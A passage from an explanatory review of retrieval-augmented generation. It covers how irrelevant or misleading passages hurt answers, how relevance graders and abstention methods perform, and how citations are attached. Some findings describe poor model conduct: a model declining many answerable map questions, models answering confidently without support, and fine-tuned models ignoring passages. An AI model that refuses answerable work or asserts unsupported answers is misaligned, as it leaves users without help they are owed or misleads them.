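|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Search results | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Reranked search results | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Hard | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

The largest overall gain over ordinary training was 7.6 points, for the smaller model on another benchmark. Most of the improvement came from questions that no passage answered. The training had rewarded correct answers even to these questions, so the models learned to ignore the passages and rely on memory. That raises accuracy, but a verifier would find no support for these answers in the retrieved text.

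### Does random text help?

An earlier paper, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024), reported that high-ranking passages without the answer lowered accuracy, while adding random documents raised it by up to 35%. The finding attracted attention because it implied that adding unrelated text to the prompt could improve a system's answers.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result and traced it to the experimental set-up. The original models, Llama 2 and MPT, could write at most 15 tokens. Their prompt asked for an answer of no more than five tokens, or the code "NO-RES" if the documents contained none. With only the right document, the models often gave a truncated answer or "NO-RES", and extra documents made these failures less frequent. The problem was clearest with Llama 3, whose accuracy rose from 14.6% with the right document alone to 68.7%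 with 12 random ones added, because 73.6% of its outputs without the random documents contained placeholder text such as a row of underscores.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the "NO-RES" option. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the right document alone and 85.1% with 14 random ones added. Across five models, adding random documents lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a second prompt, Qwen2.5 gained about two points, but the other models lost accuracy. Later work therefore did not reproduce the benefit of random text, but it did confirm that such text can be nearly harmless.

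That holds when the right document comes directly before the question, as it did in these tests. In the original set-up, placing 14 random documents between the right document and the question cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5% to 35.5%. Irrelevant documents may also do more harm on harder subjects. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) mixed 20 unrelated documents into the search results for biomedical questions. Llama 3.1 70B then answered 26–34% of the questions correctly, depending on the retriever, compared with 41% when it received no documents.

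A sentence with no bearing on the question can still make a model less accurate. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how small open models complete phrases such as "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" in front lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 2.3, although the sentence suggests no other city. Part of the cause is a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. The added sentence draws some of their attention away from the question, which weakens their contribution to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks.

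### True passages about the wrong year or place

Many wrongly retrieved passages are true but about something else, like the Spanish leave rule. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions around such passages. One question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, while its passage gives the wage for 2016. The paper tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions the models could answer without any passage, adding only the misleading passage switched 29.3% of their answers to the value it contained. When the right passage was also included, only 0.9% switched.

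That is a much smaller effect than Amiraz and colleagues measured next to a right passage. The models in *MisleadQA* already knew the answers, and every passage stated its year, place or subject. Wang and colleagues also tested false versions, which attached the wrong value to the right year or place and misled the models 21.0% of the time even when the right passage was present. An outdated Irish rule stored without its date reads like these false versions, so it is probably more dangerous than the Spanish rule.

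When asked directly whether a true but misplaced passage applied to the question, models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time. Even when they judged this correctly, they chose the wrong value 20.3% of the time when they had to answer from that passage alone. Telling them to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, but mainly because they abstained far more often, and accuracy fell even when the right passage was present. These results favour removing such a passage over warning the model about it, provided the grader is better than these models at detecting that a passage does not apply.

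### Answering without enough information

Sometimes the search returns no adequate passage, and the model should abstain. Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient in 115 question-context pairs, then tested whether a model could apply the same definition. Their prompt has the model list the smaller questions it would need to settle, answer each from the context, and then give a verdict. With one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time.

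The labels separate two kinds of error:

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient context, so the differences between models are uncertain. On larger benchmarks that the automatic labeller sorted, wrong answers often outnumbered abstentions. Retrieval made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it.

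The errors with sufficient context limit what a grader can achieve, because the model answered wrongly even with the necessary information in its context. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also be too strict. Models answer some of these questions correctly because the context fills the one gap in their parametric knowledge or clarifies an ambiguous question. They guess the answers to others, especially yes-or-no questions.

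Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the language model's estimate that its answer was correct. A simple statistical model uses the two signals to estimate the risk of error, and the system abstains when the risk is too high. The share of correct answers among those the system gave rose by 2–10%, depending on the language model and on how many questions the system was allowed to decline. The gain over using the language model's confidence alone was largest on HotpotQA, but there was no gain for Gemma on Musique, a benchmark of multi-step questions.

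Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples in which they had replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", only where the context was insufficient. On HotpotQA, the model's abstentions fell from 9.2% to 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%.

### Harm from length alone

Every extra passage also makes the prompt longer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes settings in which the model received the right passage more often but gave worse answers. More distraction or a longer prompt could explain the decline.

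Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated the effect of input length by placing padding between the evidence and the question. With exam questions padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the full problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when they used blank space as padding, and when they blocked the model from attending to the padding, which left only the greater distance between evidence and question.

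Commercial models varied widely when tested with 30,000 tokens of blank space. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and 1 point on exam questions. Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics problems, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the exam questions. Twelve passages of 300 tokens total only 3,600 tokens, about half the shortest padding tested, so length is probably a smaller concern than distraction for an ordinary RAG system. Length matters more for systems that load whole documents.

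### How much of the effect remains in newer models

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, measured topic and length separately on three recent models. Each of their 270 questions has its answer in one long document. They added up to four other documents of 10 to 40 pages, either on the same topic or on unrelated topics, and kept the two groups similar in length. Accuracy with four added documents was as follows:

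| Model | Source document alone | Four added, same topic | Four added, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

These models resist distraction fairly well. Documents on the same topic lowered their scores by 0.7 to 6.2 points, and unrelated documents by 1.5 to 3.7. When Luo and colleagues pooled the tests with two and four documents, same-topic documents hurt gpt-5-mini's score significantly more than unrelated ones. For Gemini, unrelated documents did more harm in the tests with four. The scoring counts refusals as wrong, so some of the loss may come from the models refusing more often.

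Passages written to mislead can do far more damage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 with either a random document or a distractor, which another model had written to seem relevant to the question without helping to answer it. Across three question-answering benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.0% on clean input, 77.0% with a random document and 44.8% with a distractor. The damage varied widely between models. On one benchmark, distractors lowered Gemini's score from 84.0% to 33.0%, but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0% to 72.4%. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for a small model whose scores were combined using a harmonic mean. A single very low score can pull down a harmonic mean, and this model scored 0.8% on one tool-use task.

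*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) provides only weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is resistant to irrelevant passages. The model's score fell only from 99.7% to about 99.3% when filler on the same topic replaced the reference articles. But it scored 78.6% without any retrieval, so the filler must have revealed many of the answers.

Progress on abstaining is clearer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about land change from satellite images, and 12 of its questions have insufficient evidence. Each model attempted these questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of 36 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 36, while the leading models of 2024 abstained on only 50–62% of Joren and colleagues' insufficient cases. The tasks differ, and *EarthRecord* accepts "insufficient evidence" as an explicit answer, which makes abstaining easier. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5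 runs, so the improvement isn't universal. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models can notice that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer.

Some of the newest models abstain too readily. On 41 answerable *EarthRecord* questions that required recognizing something on a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs. It declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

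## Experiments with relevance graders

A grader can prevent the mistakes that distracting passages cause, but only if it recognizes those passages and keeps the useful ones. For recent models the possible gain is modest, since four extra documents lowered the scores of the models that Luo and colleagues tested by about six points at most. Most experiments with graders used older or smaller models, where the possible gain was larger.

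### How a grader judges a passage

The simplest grader is a prompt that asks a language model whether a passage helps answer the question. The system runs the prompt on each passage separately and keeps those for which the model answers yes. This method needs no training, but a yes-or-no answer gives the designer no score threshold to adjust.

To get a number, the system can ask the model for a rating, or read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". It then keeps the passages that score above a threshold. A score can also combine several considerations. Garg, Raj and Anitha D (2025), in *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, propose

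S = α · sim(q, d) + β · R(d), with α + β = 1

where sim is the cosine similarity between question and document, and R rates how reliable the document's source is. If R took account of a document's age, this score could push the 2023 leave rule below the threshold.

A cross-encoder is a model trained to score how relevant a passage is to a question. Rerankers usually have this design, and applying a cut-off to the score turns a reranker into a grader. Because a cross-encoder reads the question and the passage as one text, it can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage, but it has to run again for every new pair.

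Large models grade relevance better than small ones but cost more to run. Jeong tested how far training can help a small model close the gap in quality, using Llama 3.1 405B's grades for 45,000 question-article pairs as the correct answers. Jeong trained Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, on 36,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 9,000. Precision is the share of approved articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant articles that the grader approves.

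| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, no extra training | 13% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 17% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned with a classification layer | 78% | 67% |

Without extra training, the small model approved about 87% of all pairs, so it barely distinguished relevant articles from irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning helped only once Jeong added a final layer that outputs one of two labels. The resulting grader is precise for its size, but it discards a third of the relevant articles.

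The test also favored the trained model. Jeong split the data into training and test sets by pair rather than by question, and there were only 160 questions, so the model had almost certainly seen every test question during training. The abstract of Jeong's conference version ranks the small model above Llama 3.1 70B, but the results in the table contradict this. Jeong did not test whether the filtered articles led to better answers.

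### Moving the threshold on a two-step question

Suppose an employee asks the leave assistant, "How many weeks of paid parental leave does the payroll manager get?" The answer takes two steps, because the system has to find out where the payroll manager works before it can pick a rule. A grader scores five passages from 0 to 1 (the scores are invented):

| Passage | Text | Score | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
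| Irish handbook, 2026 | From 1 January 2026, anyone employed in Ireland may take 20 weeks of parental leave at full pay. | 0.91 | Yes |
| Spanish handbook, 2026 | Employees in Spain get 24 weeks of paid parental leave. | 0.88 | No |
| Managers' guide | Managers record parental leave in the staff portal. | 0.62 | No |
| Return-to-work page | Parents coming back from leave may ask for shorter hours. | 0.41 | No |
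| Staff directory | The payroll manager works in the Dublin office. | 0.23 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.90, the grader keeps only the Irish rule. The model may correctly answer "20 weeks", but nothing in its context connects the payroll manager with Ireland. At 0.80, the grader also keeps the Spanish rule, and the model has to guess between two countries. At 0.50, the grader adds the managers' guide, which doesn't help. It keeps the directory entry only when the threshold is 0.23 or lower, and then it removes nothing.

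No threshold works here, because the grader scores each passage separately and the directory entry is useful only in combination with the leave rule. For the original question, which named Ireland, a threshold of 0.90 would have been ideal. The best threshold therefore depends on the kind of question, and a designer who tunes it on simple questions will lose evidence on harder ones.

One remedy is to make the grader lenient. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) prompts a language model to list only the passages to remove, with the instruction "When in doubt, KEEP the document." In the paper's example, the question is about Terry Richardson's age. The grader keeps a page about him even if it doesn't give his date of birth, but removes a page about Tony Richardson. Under the same rule, the grader would keep the directory entry, since it concerns the payroll manager.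 It would probably also keep the managers' guide and the return-to-work page, so the prompt would be hardly any shorter.

A lenient filter keeps passages that mention something in the question, but a passage needed for a later step may not mention anything in it. In another of their examples, the question is in what city the lead scientist who broke the Enigma code was buried. The system first identifies Alan Turing, then searches for his burial place. The filter still compares the new results with the original question, which doesn't mention Turing. A filter that followed the prompt literally would remove a page about his burial that doesn't mention Enigma. A language model may keep the page because its training data included text about Turing, but not about a company's staff.

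The filter's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are consistent with this concern. They were 76% on TriviaQA, a benchmark of mostly single-step questions, and 56–69% on three multi-step benchmarks. Aghajani Asl and colleagues note that the filter sometimes removed useful passages despite the instruction.

### Self-RAG: one model that grades and writes

Two systems from 2023 and 2024 shaped most later work. In the earlier one, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, taught Llama 2 to insert short verdicts, which they call reflection tokens, into its own text. There are four kinds:

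- whether the model should search before it continues
- whether a passage is relevant to the question
- whether the passage supports the new sentence fully, partially or not at all
- how useful the answer is, from 1 to 5

The model therefore contains both a relevance grader and a rough verifier. To train it, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 produce between 4,000 and 20,000 sample verdicts of each kind. A second model, the critic, learned to imitate them and agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of verdict. The critic then added verdicts to a large collection of questions and answers. The final model learned from this collection to write both the text and the verdicts, so it doesn't need the critic once it is trained.

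It produces an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model decides whether the next sentence needs a search.
2. If it does, the system retrieves several passages. The model takes each one separately, gives a verdict on its relevance and writes a candidate sentence from it.
3. The model judges how well the passage supports each candidate and how useful the candidate is.
4. The system scores the candidates and continues with the best ones.

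The score of a candidate sentence y written from passage d is

f(y, d) = p(y) + w₁ · s(relevance) + w₂ · s(support) + w₃ · s(usefulness)

Here p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Each s is the probability of the most favorable verdict, relative to the other verdicts of its kind. The designer chooses the weights, and a larger w₂ favors well-supported sentences over fluent ones. An irrelevant passage still produces a candidate sentence, but it should score lower than a better one.

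The weakness of this design is that the same model grades the passages and writes the answer. If it wrongly assumes that the Spanish leave rule applies to everyone, it will probably write "24 weeks" and rate the passage relevant and supportive. A separate grader reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the same passages tend to mislead different models, as Amiraz and colleagues found.

### Corrective RAG: keep, replace or combine

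Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use a separate grader, a T5 model with 770 million parameters. They trained it with PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions about people, places and works. Text from the Wikipedia page that a question is about served as the relevant examples, and other search results served as the irrelevant ones. The grader scores each retrieved passage, usually ten per question, between −1 and 1. An upper and a lower threshold turn the scores into one of three verdicts:

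- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, grades every strip, drops the poor ones and joins the rest.
- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web, using keywords that ChatGPT derives from the question. It trims the web pages in the same way.
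- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system combines the trimmed passages with the trimmed web text.

"Correct" means only that the grader rated the search results as reliable. On PopQA the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded all the passages only when every one scored close to the minimum. Yan and colleagues added the middle verdict because early versions with two verdicts depended too heavily on the grader's accuracy.

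They tested the system with ordinary Llama 2 and with the model trained for Self-RAG. These are the shares of correct answers on PopQA:

| System | Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG's model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Plain RAG plus web text | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Self-RAG | 29.0% | 54.9% |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Corrective RAG without the "ambiguous" verdict | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Corrective RAG without trimming | 49.8% | 54.2% |

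Self-RAG fails with ordinary Llama 2, which was not trained to write the verdicts. Corrective RAG works with both models, and the web text explains only a small part of its gain. The three-way verdict also contributes little, since removing any one verdict lowered the score by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Trimming matters much more, because without it Corrective RAG scored slightly below plain RAG when using Llama 2 and only slightly above it when using the other model. The grader also scores the strips, so these results support grading, but mainly the grading of short pieces of text.

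Gains on the other three benchmarks ranged from 2.8 to 36.6 points. The largest was on true-or-false health questions, where plain RAG with Self-RAG's model scored 39.0%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so some of the improvement may have come from answering in the expected format rather than from cleaner passages.

Yan and colleagues also report that their T5 grader judged the quality of search results correctly 84.3% of the time on PopQA, compared with 58.0–64.7% for ChatGPT. But only the T5 grader had been trained on this kind of question. Among the general models without extra training in Jeong's test, the larger ones graded more accurately.

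### What the T5 grader had learned

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with the original grader, a newer small model as the writer, and Wikipedia instead of Google. Accuracy on PopQA rose from 51.4% with the baseline to 54.4% with correction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it rose only from 84.8% to 85.2%, a difference of about five questions in 1,172. The newer model could already answer most of the science questions from its training, so the grader had little to correct. Some of the PopQA gain may have arisen because the baseline used only the top passage, while the corrected version could combine strips from several.

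Yalavarthi then measured how much each word changed the grader's score in nine cases, and found that names had the largest effect. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's biography and lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. A correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?" scored poorly, perhaps because the grader's training data contained few film titles. Nine cases are too few to establish that the grader relies mostly on names, but its results on science questions are consistent with this. Those questions rarely name a person, and the grader labelled 88.3% of them "ambiguous". A grader that mostly matches names would also fail to distinguish Ireland's 2023 leave rules from its 2026 rules.

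The scores are therefore not calibrated probabilities. Yalavarthi used the same thresholds for the science questions as for PopQA. Conformal calibration on new examples could have set a sounder cut-off for them.

On PopQA, 78.1% of answers were right when the grader's verdict was "correct", 19.3% when it was "ambiguous" and 36.1% when it was "incorrect". The 78.1% is not directly comparable with plain RAG's 51.4%, although Yalavarthi treats it as an improvement, because the two figures cover different questions. The grader picks out questions with good search results, which plain RAG would also answer correctly more often. The comparison therefore shows that the grader can sort questions, but not how much it improves the answers.

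The grader also sorts some kinds of questions badly. It most often gave the verdict "correct" on 40 questions about people's religion, yet only 5% of the answers were right. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer. A grader that accepts passages for being on topic also offers no protection against a planted passage that is relevant but false.

### Grading chunks and sentences

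If short pieces are the best unit, a system can grade them from the start. *ChunkRAG* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts a new chunk wherever the similarity between neighbouring sentences drops below 0.8, and limits chunks to 500 characters. After the system retrieves chunks and removes near-duplicates, a language model scores each chunk and reviews its own score. A critic step then revises the result using rules such as checking dates for time-sensitive questions.

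The threshold is the average score μ of the chunks retrieved for that question. If the scores are close together, it rises to μ + σ, where σ is their standard deviation. Singh and colleagues intend this to keep only the best chunks when scores are similar, but because the threshold is relative, it can discard useful chunks and keep useless ones. Suppose five useful chunks score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.88 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so if the system treats them as close together, the threshold is 0.92 and it discards all five. If five useless chunks score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.16 and the system keeps the last one.

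ChunkRAG answered 64.9% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for a combination of Self-RAG and Corrective RAG and 52.8% for plain RAG. It beat the best earlier system by 1.7 points on the health questions and 0.2 on biographies. Singh and colleagues took the comparison figures from the Corrective RAG paper. Their system also rewrote the questions with GPT-4o and used a different search method and a commercial reranker, any of which could explain the gain. Their additional tests varied the removal of near-duplicates but never switched off the grader.

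Another approach is to grade a sentence by whether it adds anything to the model's existing knowledge. *SKILL-RAG* (Isoda, 2026) first trains a model to judge whether its own knowledge is enough to answer a question. The reward depends on a, the share of the model's earlier attempts at that question that were correct. The model earns 2a − 1 if it outputs "I know" and then answers correctly, −1 if it outputs "I know" and then answers wrongly, and 1 − 2a if it outputs "I don't know". If nine out of ten earlier attempts were correct, a correct answer earns 0.8 and "I don't know" earns −0.8.

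The trained model then grades each retrieved sentence, and the system keeps a sentence only if adding it to the prompt raises the probability of "Yes, I know". On four benchmarks and two models, accuracy was 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than with standard RAG. Compared with Self-RAG, it ranged from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher, although Isoda concludes that the method consistently outperforms other RAG variants. Isoda did not test the filter separately from the training.

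Judging evidence by whether it raises a model's confidence is also risky. The Spanish leave rule could make a model more confident about the number of weeks. A sentence that confirms an answer the model would already give may not raise its confidence, so the filter may drop it and leave the answer with no passage to cite. A grader tuned only for accuracy can therefore make backtracking harder.

In Isoda's comparison, filtering slightly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. With Llama 2, standard RAG scored 39.0%, Corrective RAG scored 38.5%, and FILCO, an earlier sentence filter, scored 38.1%. With the newer Qwen3 8B, they scored 41.3%, 40.5%, and 40.8%, respectively.

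### Weighting tokens inside the model

Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, move the filter inside the language model, so that the retrieved passages never enter the prompt. The method works as follows:

1. A small text encoder turns every token of the retrieved passages into a vector, and a trained layer converts it to the format that the language model uses internally. Call the result cⱼ for token j.
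2. The language model reads only the question and what it has written so far. Its internal state at the last token, h, represents what it is working on.
3. A gate compares each passage token with that state and gives it a weight between 0 and 1: γⱼ = σ(W · [cⱼ; h] + b). Here [cⱼ; h] is the two vectors joined end to end, W and b are trained numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range.
4. The system multiplies γⱼ by a second trained weight, μⱼ, which depends only on the token's position. Tokens from the top-ranked passage can therefore count for more.
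5. It adds up the weighted token vectors, normalizes the sum and adds a scaled version to h. The model then predicts its next word from the changed state.

During training, a penalty on large gate values pushes the filter to use few tokens. Only the encoder and the added parts are trained, while the language model stays fixed. Since no gate value reaches exactly 0, the filter weakens tokens rather than deleting them, so the system has no definite list of accepted passages to show the reader.

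Chen and colleagues trained the filter in two ways, either on the benchmark it would face or on 150,000 general examples. These are average F1 scores on four question-answering benchmarks, where F1 measures the overlap between an answer and the reference answer:

| Writer | Plain RAG | Filter trained on the benchmark | Filter trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
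| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 |

Plain RAG had no training on the benchmarks, so the third column is not an equal comparison. With general training, the filter improved two models by about three points and made no difference to the other two, including the largest. On five medical benchmarks, general training raised scores by 1.0 to 2.8 points. The filter also lost less accuracy than the alternatives when Chen and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the retrieved text with unrelated medical articles.

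An ablation, which removes one part of the system at a time, complicates the explanation. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the full system averaged 25.2. The average fell to 24.4 without the gate, to 24.1 when whole chunks were weighted instead of tokens, and to 22.2 without what Chen and colleagues call the token mask, which appears to be the position weights. If so, the gate, which uses the question, contributed less than the position weights, which don't. On HotpotQA, the system scored higher without the gate (23.7) than with it (20.4).

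### When the grader asks for another search

When a grader rejects too many passages, the system can search again, as in Corrective RAG. Aghajani Asl and colleagues extend this into a loop. A language model splits the question into up to four searches, the lenient filter removes unrelated results, and another prompt lists the facts that the answer requires and marks those that the evidence confirms. If facts are missing, the model writes new searches for them. This checklist handles the payroll question better than any threshold on single passages, because the evidence is assessed as a whole.

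They tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, using the same retriever and writer, Llama 3 8B, as the plain RAG baseline. On HotpotQA, F1 rose from 34.2 with plain RAG to 39.8 with one round and 44.7 with up to three. They did not test a version without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from filtering. Using the much larger Llama 3.1 70B for filtering and writing, with a reasoning model for some questions, raised the HotpotQA score only to 45.3.

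The loop needs a limit because searching again cannot find information that the collection does not contain. Among 200 errors that Aghajani Asl and colleagues examined, failed searches were the largest group, at 32.5%, and these searches failed mainly because the information was not in the collection. For example, if no document contained a rule on notice periods, the leave assistant would not find one however many times it searched.

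The check for missing facts is also unreliable. It caused 24.5% of the errors, some by stopping too early, while the filter caused 1.5% (three errors). On TriviaQA, the check was right about whether the evidence was sufficient only 54.4% of the time.

Aghajani Asl and colleagues stop after three rounds because, they argue, a fourth makes the answers worse. A judge model ranked the four-round answers lower on every benchmark, but F1 scores rose or barely changed (from 44.7 to 45.6 on HotpotQA, for example), so the harm is uncertain. The fourth round also increased average token use on HotpotQA from about 17,300 to 20,300 per question.

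### Delay and cost

Grading delays the start of an answer. Yan and colleagues measured an average of 0.36 seconds per question for plain RAG, 0.51 for Corrective RAG and 0.74 for Self-RAG. These times exclude retrieval and data processing, so a live web search would add to the delay. Aghajani Asl and colleagues counted about five model calls per question for a single round and eight for up to three rounds on HotpotQA. ChunkRAG scores each chunk in three stages. If each stage needed its own call, 20 chunks would take 60 model calls. Singh and colleagues list the heavy computation as a limitation.

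A shorter prompt reduces total compute only if the grader uses much less compute per token than the writer. With ten passages of 300 tokens each and no grader, the writer reads 3,000 tokens. A grader of the same size also reads 3,000, and if it drops half the passages, the writer reads another 1,500, so the total rises by 50%. If the grader is a tenth of the writer's size, the total compute is roughly what the writer would use to read 1,800 tokens. This is the practical case for small graders like Jeong's, provided that they lose less evidence.

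Whether ReFilter is faster than plain RAG depends on how many questions the system handles at once. With one question at a time, ReFilter took 280 milliseconds, compared with 212 for plain RAG. With 64 at a time, ReFilter was faster, at 129 milliseconds per question compared with 159, because it keeps the passages out of the prompt. It must also store a vector for every token, which added 675 megabytes in the test.

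Some filtering can happen before anyone asks a question. In *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering*, Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026) shrank a search index by 25–36% by removing repetitive chunks. Filtering in advance adds no delay per question, but it can't take into account which chunks are relevant to that question.

### Accuracy is not the same as less hallucination

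Nearly all these experiments measure success by the number of correct answers. A grader can raise that number even if the model still adds unsupported details, or answers from memory after the grader has removed every passage. In Yalavarthi's reproduction, an "incorrect" verdict left the model with no passages, yet it correctly answered 73% of the questions about countries that received this verdict. These answers count as successes, although no retrieved text supports them.

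The biography test comes closer to measuring hallucination because it is scored on the individual facts in a long answer, using FactScore. Corrective RAG raised the FactScore from 44.9 to 47.7 with Llama 2 and from 59.2 to 74.1 with Self-RAG's model. Self-RAG alone reached 81.2 with that model, which suggests that checking each sentence for support matters more in long answers than cleaning up the search results.

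Direct evidence is limited. Garg and colleagues report 40% fewer hallucinations with their combined score and an option to answer "unknown", but their results table doesn't include a system without these features. The table's hallucination scores for three small models are 0.14, 0.85 and 0.28, which are close to 1/7, 6/7 and 2/7, so the test may have had as few as seven questions.

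## Experiments with methods that link answers to sources

Even when a grader leaves only useful passages, the reader needs to know which passage supports each sentence. The model can cite as it writes, add citations after finishing the draft, or pick out quotations first and write from those. Schreieder and colleagues found 126 papers on attribution to external sources. In 58% of them, the system retrieves passages before the model writes, and in 18% it looks for evidence afterwards. The user supplies the documents in 20%, and the model searches partway through its answer in only 4%.

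### Citing while writing

The prompt contains numbered passages, an instruction to cite them, and often a worked example or two. The model then generates citation markers the same way it generates words. For example, it writes "Employees in Ireland get 20 weeks of paid parental leave" and adds a marker for passage 2. The method takes a single pass and very few extra tokens.

Software can easily remove a citation marker for a passage that doesn't exist, but a marker that points to the wrong passage is harder to catch without a verifier. The model also writes each sentence before adding its citation, so if no passage supports the sentence, the model can only leave the citation out or attach a bad one.

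### Choosing quotations first

The order can be reversed:

1. The model copies out the parts of the passages that bear on the question.
2. Software checks that each quotation appears in its source and discards any that don't.
3. The model writes the answer from the remaining quotations and cites the one behind each sentence.

A model that has found no quotation about notice periods has less basis for writing about them. However, the quotations it selects limit the quality of the answer. If the model copies "anyone employed in Ireland may take 20 weeks of parental leave at full pay" from the 2026 handbook but leaves out "From 1 January 2026", the employee can't learn from the final answer when the rule took effect.

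### Writing first, then checking each claim

Suppose the leave assistant drafts two sentences: "Employees in Ireland have had 20 weeks of paid parental leave since January 2025. They must apply at least six weeks before it starts, and their manager records it in the staff portal." The draft cites the 2023 Irish handbook after the first sentence and nothing after the second. The system splits the draft into four claims and checks each against candidate passages.

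| Claim | Candidate passages | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in Ireland get 20 weeks of paid parental leave. | Irish handbook, 2023; Irish handbook, 2026 | The 2023 edition contradicts it, and the 2026 edition supports it. | Re-point the citation to the 2026 edition |
| The 20 weeks have applied since January 2025. | Irish handbook, 2026 | The passage gives January 2026. | Revise the date and cite the passage |
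| Employees in Ireland must apply at least six weeks before their leave starts. | Managers' guide; return-to-work page | Neither passage mentions notice. | Delete the claim |
| Managers record the leave in the staff portal. | Managers' guide | The passage supports it. | Attach a citation |

The employee receives this answer: "Employees in Ireland have had 20 weeks of paid parental leave since January 2026. Their manager records it in the staff portal." The first sentence now cites the 2026 handbook, and the second cites the managers' guide.

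Splitting the draft matters because its first sentence combines a correct figure with a wrong date. A verifier that judged the whole sentence would reject it, and the system might delete the correct figure along with the wrong date. Revising is the riskiest of the four actions because it assumes that the passage is right wherever it conflicts with the draft. If the search had found only the 2023 handbook, the same procedure would have changed 20 weeks to 14.

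### ALCE: an early comparison

Gao and colleagues tested simple versions of these methods in ALCE, the 2023 benchmark for which they defined citation recall and precision. Two of its three datasets are ASQA, which contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5, which contains "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. Each contributes 1,000 questions. These are the results for ChatGPT:

| Method | ASQA: correctness | ASQA: citation recall | ELI5: correctness | ELI5: citation recall |
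|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing, from five passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 12.0% | 51.1% |
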